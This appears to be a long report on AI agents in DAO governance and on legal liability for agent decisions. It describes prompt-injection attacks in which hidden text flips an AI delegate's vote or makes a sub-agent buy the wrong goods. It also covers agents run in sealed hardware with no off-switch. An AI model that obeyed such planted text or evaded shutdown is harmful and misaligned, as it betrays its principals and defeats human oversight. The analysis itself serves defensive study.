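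Members who don't have time to vote can often delegate their votes to someone else. This gets more votes cast but tends to concentrate power further, because most DAOs let an account delegate to only one other account. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power was 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. At 0x, which lets holders split their votes among several delegates, delegation made power less concentrated.

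One vote per token prevents Sybil attacks, since a holder gains nothing by dividing tokens among a hundred accounts. But it gives the most say to whoever has the most money. The 40 workshops know one another, so they could verify each member and give each one vote. Large public DAOs seldom do this. Pahari and colleagues found that only two of 48 checked voters' identities.

### Buying control of a DAO

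Anyone who can buy a DAO's governance tokens can buy votes. In mid-2024, a large investor known as Humpy accumulated COMP, the token that governs the lending service Compound, and used it to pass a proposal to send part of Compound's reserves to a vault that Humpy controlled. Balietti and colleagues put the amount at 30% of the reserves, although they cite only a news report. Many members considered this an attack, but Humpy had won the vote under the DAO's rules.

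Low turnout makes such a takeover cheaper. Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens worth $1 each, and the holders of 630,000 of them (6.3%) normally vote. Someone who buys 640,000 tokens can outvote those holders even if they all oppose the proposal. The purchase costs $640,000 if it doesn't push up the price, and the buyer can sell the tokens afterwards. If the DAO's purchasing agent controls $2 million, the attack could be very profitable. The proposal could also look harmless, because it only needs to add a company the buyer owns to the list of approved suppliers.

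A waiting period gives members time to notice the change and pause the agent. A DAO can also require voters to stake their tokens, which prevents them from selling the tokens for a fixed time. A buyer who robs the DAO would then be stuck with tokens that are losing value. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in 10 of which the attacker bought tokens on the open market. They report that no DAO with staking had suffered an attack of this kind.

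However, staking can concentrate power. Some DAOs give the most votes to holders who lock up their tokens for as long as four years. Many holders would rather keep the right to sell, so they give their tokens to a company that stakes them, gets the votes, and issues a tradable substitute. One such company, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, a currency exchange. If Curve's members voted on an agent's authority, Convex could decide the result alone.

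### Agents that no one can switch off

The arrangements described so far rely on someone being able to stop the agent once the DAO decides to. Some developers design agents so that no one can. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who work with such agents and analysed ten public recordings of talks and panels.

The agents run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. An agent can create its private keys there, so only the agent can spend its money. It can then buy its own computing power from a network of machines that no single company controls.

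Developers told Hu and colleagues that people trust these agents because no owner can interfere with them or take their money. For the same reason, the agents have no off-switch by default. Adding one would give its holder the control the design was meant to remove. A DAO could hold the switch, but the agent would keep running during the vote. Giving the switch to an emergency council instead would return control to a few people.

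One developer described an automatic switch in Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and create new agents. If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running that agent. The switch depends only on market value, so it would not stop a harmful agent that makes money, for example by fraud.

Sealing an agent also doesn't protect it from manipulation through what it reads. The hardware running one Spore.fun agent kept its operators from changing its software, but attackers flooded the agent's social media feed with posts about a token until it treated the token as its own.

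Most of these agents still depend on services that someone can cut off. One interviewee said that they collapse without data feeds or access to outside software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that an agent with its own wallet still relies on servers that an operator can shut down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicts that agents could soon be able to sustain themselves without people. An agent that runs entirely on a blockchain would be much harder to stop. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), halting a smart contract called The DAO in 2016 required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network.

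The interviews show how developers think about the problem, but they don't measure how many unstoppable agents exist or how much harm they cause. Hu and colleagues recruited people with experience deploying these agents, partly through referrals, so the sample probably has a higher share of supporters than the general public. The dilemma doesn't depend on the sample, because nobody can correct an agent that nobody can interfere with.

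### How DAO-AI votes

A workshop owner who has no time to read proposals could let an AI agent vote for them. Capponi and colleagues tested how one such agent, DAO-AI, would have voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap and the lending service Aave.

For each proposal, the software collected the text, the forum discussion, the progress of the vote, market data and the results of similar proposals. It gave these to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to choose the option that would most help the DAO grow in the long term and to explain its choice.

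DAO-AI agreed with the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter who had taken part in at least five votes. Capponi and colleagues conclude that DAO-AI could stand in for an average voter.

| Type of proposal | Number | DAO-AI agreed with the outcome | Humans agreed with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, proposing a change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
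| Two options, not proposing a change | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Several options, proposing a change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| Several options, not proposing a change | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |

The human figures here average about 88% when weighted by the number of proposals, so DAO-AI leads by about 4 percentage points instead of 16. The 76.6% figure gives every qualifying voter equal weight, however many proposals they voted on.

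### Why agreement does not show good judgement

Most of these votes were not close. The winning option received an average of 94% of the voting power, and in half the votes it received about 99% or more. If 92% of proposals pass, a program that always votes yes will match the outcome on 92% of them without reading any of them. Capponi and colleagues compared DAO-AI with human voters but not with one that always votes yes.

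DAO-AI did much worse on close votes, where one more delegate is most likely to change the result. In 156 proposals where the winning side had at most 60% of the voting power, it agreed with the outcome 54.2% of the time. On the 118 of these with two options, it agreed 58.1% of the time. With so few proposals, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 49% to 67%, so DAO-AI may have done no better than chance.

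DAO-AI had access to information about how the vote was going, so it might also have copied the emerging result. Capponi and colleagues ran it again without the discussion or the running totals, and it still matched 91.7% of the outcomes, which makes simple copying unlikely. But the results were public, and some may have been in the model's training data. Hiding the totals would not correct for that. A better test would use only proposals made after the model's training ended.

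Even perfect agreement with vote outcomes would not show good judgement, because a DAO can make a bad decision. A delegate that voted for Humpy's proposal, for example, would have agreed with the outcome. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) notes that a high approval rate may reflect trust among members or high centralisation. If a few large holders decide most votes, DAO-AI's score partly measures how well it predicts their choices.

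Capponi and colleagues also examined token prices after each vote. Prices rose after 32% to 52% of the decisions that DAO-AI supported, depending on the type of proposal, and after 46% to 48% of those the DAOs adopted. They take this as evidence that DAO-AI's choices make economic sense. But the two sets contain mostly the same decisions, so similar results would be expected. Prices also move for many reasons unrelated to the vote.

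### Making an AI delegate change its vote

An AI delegate reads text written by people who want its vote. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes building one with Claude Opus 4.5 and telling it how he thinks companies should be run. He tested it on a shareholder proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks from its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given.

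He then hid a message in the proposal where human readers could not see it. The message contained false claims about who supported the proposal and an instruction for the delegate to vote for it. The delegate changed its recommendation to yes. He says the whole attack took about ten minutes.

He also built an adviser that imitated ISS, a company that advises investors on how to vote their shares. It agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, though small changes to its instructions noticeably altered this rate. This adviser was harder to manipulate, but he reversed one of its recommendations by adding a visible section that presented the proposal as a priority for large investors.

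These are demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. He notes that models often detect hidden text, and newer ones may be better at this. But an attacker can test many versions of a proposal in private and submit only the one that works. If many members use the same model, their delegates may also make the same mistake, as AI reviewers do. Free Systems reports that JPMorgan is replacing its human voting advisers with an AI system that covers $7 trillion in client assets. An attacker who found wording that influenced such a system could affect votes at many companies.

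Models can also be swayed without an attack. In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang, Dailisan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 a voting task that people had already done. The order of the options and the voting method affected how the models voted, and their collective choices could be less diverse than people's. Assigning the models different personas reduced some of the biases. Both models are now long out of date, so the study shows what to test for rather than how a current delegate would behave. People have similar weaknesses. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that an option's ballot position is also associated with how much support DAO voters give it.

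### What makes a human delegate good

Research on human delegates suggests a better test than agreement with past votes, namely whether delegates vote in the interests of the people they represent. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* applied this test to delegates in MakerDAO, one of the earliest large DAOs. Delegates were more likely to vote correctly if they had relevant expertise and their interests matched those of token holders. Those with potential conflicts of interest tended to vote against token holders' interests. Holders noticed this and gave more votes to delegates who served them well.

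The study also found that MakerDAO's token did better when delegation worked better. This is a correlation, so other things may have caused both. The study did not examine AI delegates directly, but its findings suggest two checks for members. An AI delegate has no tokens of its own, but the company that writes its instructions may have a stake in the vote, so the workshops should find out whether a supplier paid for their delegate. They should also test it on proposals where they know which choice would have served them best, including some that passed and should not have.

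The MakerDAO result also depends on members paying attention. A workshop owner who appoints an AI delegate to avoid reading proposals may never notice that the delegate votes badly. The owner could review a few of its votes each month, particularly close votes and votes on expensive proposals.

Paying delegates by results does not fully solve the problem. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who care only about their pay and the effort of becoming informed. In this model, if one option looks more likely to be right from the start, no payment rule can make honest voting strictly the best choice at every level of effort. A delegate paid for siding with the majority, like UMA's voters, has a reason to follow it. AI greatly reduces the effort of reading a proposal, but it doesn't remove that incentive.

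### What live AI delegates have done

A few AI delegates have cast real votes, not just simulated ones. According to Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, the company's agents voted on the blockchain in ENS DAO, which governs a naming service for Ethereum. Each agent follows the DAO's constitution and a "bias prompt", a set of priorities such as funding public goods. It votes yes or no, or abstains, and gives a reason. Blockful calls this voting "unbiased", although the prompts are meant to make each agent favour certain priorities.

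Blockful also planned to create five agents for Arbitrum DAO and ask the DAO to delegate a million tokens to each. Token holders would choose the priorities of three agents in a contest, and Blockful would write the priorities of the other two. The announcement shows that AI agents can cast valid votes, but it offers no evidence that they voted well or that Arbitrum granted the request.

Other projects would give agents more power. Balietti and colleagues describe Ailve DAO, an attempt to have one AI agent handle all proposals, control the voting results and pay out funds, so that members would no longer make the decisions. Standards for agents that decide as a group are at an early stage. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that Ethereum's repository added a draft, ERC-8436, in October 2026.

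If the workshops use AI delegates, agents could end up voting on another agent's authority. A supplier could propose raising the purchasing agent's limit and plant text in the proposal to win the delegates' votes. Free Systems recommends using AI as one adviser among several, not as the sole decision-maker. The workshops could let delegates vote on routine matters, such as delivery days, and require the owners themselves to vote on the purchasing agent's budget, its suppliers and the power to stop it.

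## Who is legally responsible for a delegated decision

When an AI purchasing agent orders the wrong goods, someone has to bear the loss, no matter how a firm or a DAO divides oversight. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, accountability is the duty to explain the result, and liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. In a firm with human buyers, the buyer is responsible for choosing filters, the manager is accountable to the directors for the choice, and the firm is liable to the supplier for the price.

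An AI agent can take over the task of buying, but not the manager's duty to explain a purchase or the legal liability for it. The agent can supply records that help the manager explain the purchase, but it has no money and no standing in court. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) points out that an AI system can't enter into a contract, owe a customer a duty of care or be sued. Liability therefore has to fall on the people and companies behind the agent, who may disagree about which of them should pay.

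### What agency law covers

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. A firm has to honour its buyer's order in any of these cases:

- **Actual authority:** the firm told her she could place it.
- **Apparent authority:** the firm's conduct gave the supplier good reason to think she could. If the firm has always paid for her $7,000 orders, it can't refuse the next one because it privately cut her limit to $5,000.
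- **Ratification:** the firm learns of an unauthorised order and accepts it anyway, for example by using the goods.

An employer is also generally liable for harm that an employee negligently causes at work.

Parts of agency law do not carry over to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as a legal agent. A human agent agrees to act, owes the principal loyalty, and can be sued for breaking that duty. If an AI agent favours a supplier, the firm has no claim against the agent itself. An employer's liability for an employee's negligence is also hard to apply, because it depends on whether the employee was careless. A court would more naturally ask whether the firm was careless in choosing the AI agent, setting its limits or supervising it.

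Apparent authority is easier to apply to AI agents because it depends on what the principal did and what the supplier could reasonably believe. South and colleagues argue that credentials that suppliers can verify would reduce the need for this doctrine. A supplier that has seen a $5,000 limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $7,000.

Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. This rule is simple for outsiders, but it doesn't settle how the deployer and its software suppliers should share the loss. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes responsibility for AI agents as unsettled in the United States and suggests asking who was in the best position to prevent the harm.

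US contract law is more settled. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviews it. If a firm and a supplier agree on a procedure for detecting errors, and only the supplier ignores it, the Act may let the firm escape an order that the procedure would have caught. The firm could therefore agree with its suppliers that any order for more than 100 filters needs a confirmation code. The Act also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with software that offers no way to correct it, but this would not obviously help a firm whose own agent made the mistake.

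### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statement. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, read in the chatbot's reply that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

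Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

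The Air Canada decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might have had a defence. The chatbot also only gave information, and did not buy anything or make a decision on anyone's behalf.

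The Regional Court of Munich took a similar view of AI-generated statements on 28 May 2026, when it held Google directly liable for an AI summary that falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, 2026). The court treated the summary as Google's own content and rejected the argument that readers could verify it (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The ruling is a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal (Security Management).

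An important recent ruling on AI agents concerns Perplexity, whose browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions. Because those servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

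The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win. It left open contract and tort claims (tort covers civil wrongs such as negligence), and said the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* notes that the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on the question.

According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, but the ruling stayed in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 1 December, a district judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about the iPhone and iPad assistant proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

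This ruling could help or hurt a firm with a purchasing agent. If the user is the one who accesses a website, an objecting site owner may sue the firm instead of the developer. The firm would still have defences, because the federal law covers only intentional access, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether any user was liable.

In 2024, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of employers. PYMNTS instead describes the screening tool as the alleged agent. A company can be an agent in the ordinary legal sense, so the case shows that a vendor may share liability for work its customers delegate to it, but not that software can be a legal agent.

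### A wrong order placed by somebody else's sub-agent

None of these cases involves a chain of agents. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent needs 40 filters and appoints a sub-agent run by a sourcing company. The sub-agent visits an approved supplier's website, where hidden text tells it to buy a discontinued type of filter instead. It spends $1,900, which is too little to need the manager's approval. The firm can resell the filters for only $300, and the workshop stands idle for a day, losing $6,000. The total loss is

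$1,900 − $300 + $6,000 = $7,600.

| Claim | Best argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier against the firm, for the price | The sub-agent had a valid credential and stayed within its limits | The firm has a good defence if the supplier planted the text |
| Firm against the sub-agent's operator | The operator promised the right filters, or failed to guard against a known attack | The contract may cap damages and exclude lost production |
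| Firm against the purchasing agent's developer | The agent chose an unsafe sub-agent or gave it too much authority | The firm set the limits and may have accepted the risk |
| Firm against the supplier, for its losses | The supplier deceived the sub-agent to make a sale | The firm has to prove who planted the text |

Liability depends mostly on who planted the text. If the supplier did, the firm can argue that deception led to the order, so it should be able to cancel the contract and claim its losses. If a stranger put the text in a product review, the supplier may have honestly believed the order was genuine, and the firm would probably have to pay. The firm could then claim against the stranger, if it could find them. The supplier's position would be much worse if it knew about the text and left it there.

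The firm's claim against the operator depends on contract terms that perhaps nobody at the firm has read. The purchasing agent may have accepted them when it appointed the sub-agent, and electronic contracting rules can make such an agreement binding. If the terms cap damages at the $50 fee, the firm may recover almost nothing. A negligence claim might not avoid the cap, because many US courts restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial.

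The developer's contract may cap damages too. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that should buy ten chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys a single chair 1,000 times. The customer might claim gross negligence, a serious lack of care that can allow damages above a cap. To make the same claim about the filters, the firm would have to show that the developer left out basic protections. The firm can argue that the developer should have prepared for prompt injection because it is a well-known danger, but the developer can reply that the firm knew about it too.

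The outcome of a dispute will often depend on the evidence. Bucci and Lu use the term non-repudiation for records that stop a party from credibly denying that it granted authority or took an action. They add that the records' value as evidence depends on how people create, protect and keep them. Here, the operator holds the record of what the sub-agent read, so the firm should secure a contractual right to that record before any dispute.

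Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. If the firm has a 40% chance of recovering the full $7,600, its expected recovery is $3,040, so spending $5,000 on lawyers would lose it money on average. For ordinary purchases, the firm will usually do better to prevent the loss or agree in advance on who refunds what.

New European rules would not help the firm much. Agent Liability EU's *Who Is Liable When an AI Agent Makes a Mistake* notes that the revised Product Liability Directive can impose strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for defective AI systems put on the market after 9 December 2026. But the directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so it does not cover a workshop's wrong filters or lost production.

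### The EU's human-oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it.

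Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if the system may pose a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties depend on what a system is for, regardless of how autonomous it is. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit checks on individuals, education and critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. An agent that buys filters without supervision is therefore almost certainly outside Articles 14 and 26. If the firm used an agent to rank job applicants, both articles would apply even if a manager made every final decision.

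An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. From those dates, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two amounts is the maximum.

No court has yet decided whether a reviewer who automatically approves every decision satisfies Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act. On a narrow reading, such a reviewer might, because Article 14 requires the provider to make effective oversight possible and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint a suitable person. Neither article sets a minimum number of refusals, and a careful reviewer may also approve nearly everything if nearly everything is safe.

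The better reading is that a signature alone isn't enough oversight. A manager who receives 1,200 requests a day has no time to review them, so the firm would struggle to show it gave her the support Article 26 requires. The reference to automation bias would mean little if review by someone affected by it on every decision counted as adequate. Experiments have found that people often approve dangerous or unrequested actions, so a firm has less reason to assume its own reviewers are effective.

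European data-protection law supports this reading, although it is a separate law. It restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even when the lender is formally free to decide otherwise.

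### Voluntary frameworks

Singapore, the United States and a group of cybersecurity agencies have addressed AI agents more directly than the EU has, but through non-binding guidance. Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint Five Eyes advisory. Joshi and colleagues summarise its main technical recommendations.

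| Document | What it asks for | Legal force | Assessment of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems | Binding, with fines | None yet, because the duties have not started |
| Singapore's framework | Limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and inform users | Voluntary | No compulsory audit |
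| NIST's initiative | Develop standards and open protocols, and research agents' security and identity | None on firms | No finished agent standard to assess against |
| Five Eyes advisory | Check policy at every action, and keep a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority | Advice | No compulsory audit |

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework gives the most practical advice on human approval. It recommends checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, warns about automation bias, and tells organisations to check whether their oversight works. The Five Eyes advice is more technical and would require a firm to check a purchasing agent's permissions more often than once a week.

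Voluntary guidance can still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a firm took reasonable care could consider what government agencies recommended at the time. A firm that ignored the guidance might struggle to justify that after a loss, though following it would not prove that the firm was careful.

Binding rules are also missing in some areas where a firm might expect them. Joshi and colleagues report that US banking regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on managing models, although banks remain responsible for governing such systems. Private standards fill part of the gap. One of these, AIUC-1, requires organisations to prevent unauthorised actions by AI agents but does not specify how.

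### When nobody in particular runs the agent

All these duties depend on a court or regulator being able to identify a provider or deployer. A DAO may have no company, directors or address. The main US case on whether this protects a DAO from liability concerns Ooki DAO, which ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money.

The platform first belonged to a company called bZeroX. In 2021, its founders transferred control to a DAO, and one of them told members that the founders would then be unable to comply if regulators asked them to. In September 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined the company and its founders $250,000 in a settlement and sued the DAO for illegal trading. The DAO had no office to receive the documents, so the CFTC delivered them through the website's help chat and posted a notice on the DAO's forum, and the court accepted this.

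The DAO did not defend the case, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The court held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and could be liable as a "person" under commodities law. It imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to close. As a default judgment, the ruling is a limited guide to contested cases. It also did not decide whether individual token holders had to pay.

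Other courts have come closer to answering that question. In March 2023, a federal court in California let victims of a theft from the same platform pursue token holders as members of a general partnership. In 2024, another let claims proceed on the same basis against large investors in Lido DAO who had allegedly helped run it, but dismissed the claims against an investor whose alleged role was too small. These early rulings decided only whether the claims could proceed, not whether the defendants were liable.

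Partnership is risky because each partner can be liable for the whole debt. If the 40 workshops were partners and their shared purchasing agent caused $200,000 of harm, an equal share would be $5,000 each, but the victim could demand the full amount from the richest workshop. That workshop would then have to recover $195,000 from the other 39.

The CFTC's settlement counted people as members if they had voted with their tokens. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this would discourage participation. In a DAO where turnout is already low, token holders might avoid liability by not voting, even while a faulty agent keeps buying.

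A court has fewer options if an agent runs in sealed hardware and nobody can stop it. It could still pursue those who built, funded or profited from the agent, and order companies to stop hosting it or processing its payments. But such orders come after the harm, and the people involved may be anonymous or beyond the court's reach.

### Separate legal entities and compulsory insurance

The simplest remedy for the workshops is to form a limited company and make it the agent's principal. The company could own the money, sign contracts and appear in court, while each workshop would normally risk only what it had invested. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since 2021.

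A more radical proposal would give the agent itself legal personality. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. ETHOS, the untested design for decentralised oversight, also includes new legal entities for AI agents. Supporters argue that a registered entity with its own assets would give victims someone to sue, even when several companies contributed to a decision or the owner is unknown.

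The main objection to making an AI agent a legal person is that this could let the people who profit from the agent avoid liability. An owner could give the agent far less money than it would need to compensate for the harm it might cause, leaving victims with the shortfall. Companies can be underfunded in the same way, but their directors can be penalised personally. More than 150 experts opposed the European Parliament's idea of legal personhood for robots in a 2018 open letter, and the EU did not adopt it.

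A company that owns an agent already provides most of the benefits of making the agent a legal person. The company has a name, can hold assets and can be sued, and no one has to decide whether software is a person. The law would still need to prevent owners from leaving the company with too little money to pay for likely harm.

Compulsory insurance can compensate victims when the person or firm legally responsible cannot pay. Most countries require drivers to carry it for this reason. Insurers of AI agents could also charge less to firms that enforce spending limits and test their reviewers, which would reward good controls before an accident happens.

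Insurance pays only when someone is liable. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't remove the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. If the developer and the deployer had both been careful, a victim might receive nothing. Strict liability would allow the victim to be compensated, but it would also make careful firms pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

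Insurers would also have trouble setting a price. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $200,000 loss. The average annual cost is

1,000 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $2 million,

or $2,000 per firm. If the losses are independent, about ten firms claim each year, and the premiums cover them on average. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer could instead face $200 million in claims in one year and nothing in most others. The average is the same, but an insurer without large reserves would go bankrupt when its customers needed it.

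Requiring insurance for all AI agents would be premature while insurers have little data on losses. It could raise costs for small firms or push agents towards countries without the rule. The case is stronger for starting with agents that can seriously harm third parties and requiring the companies that deploy them to insure. This would need no new form of legal personality, but it would miss agents whose deployers nobody can identify.
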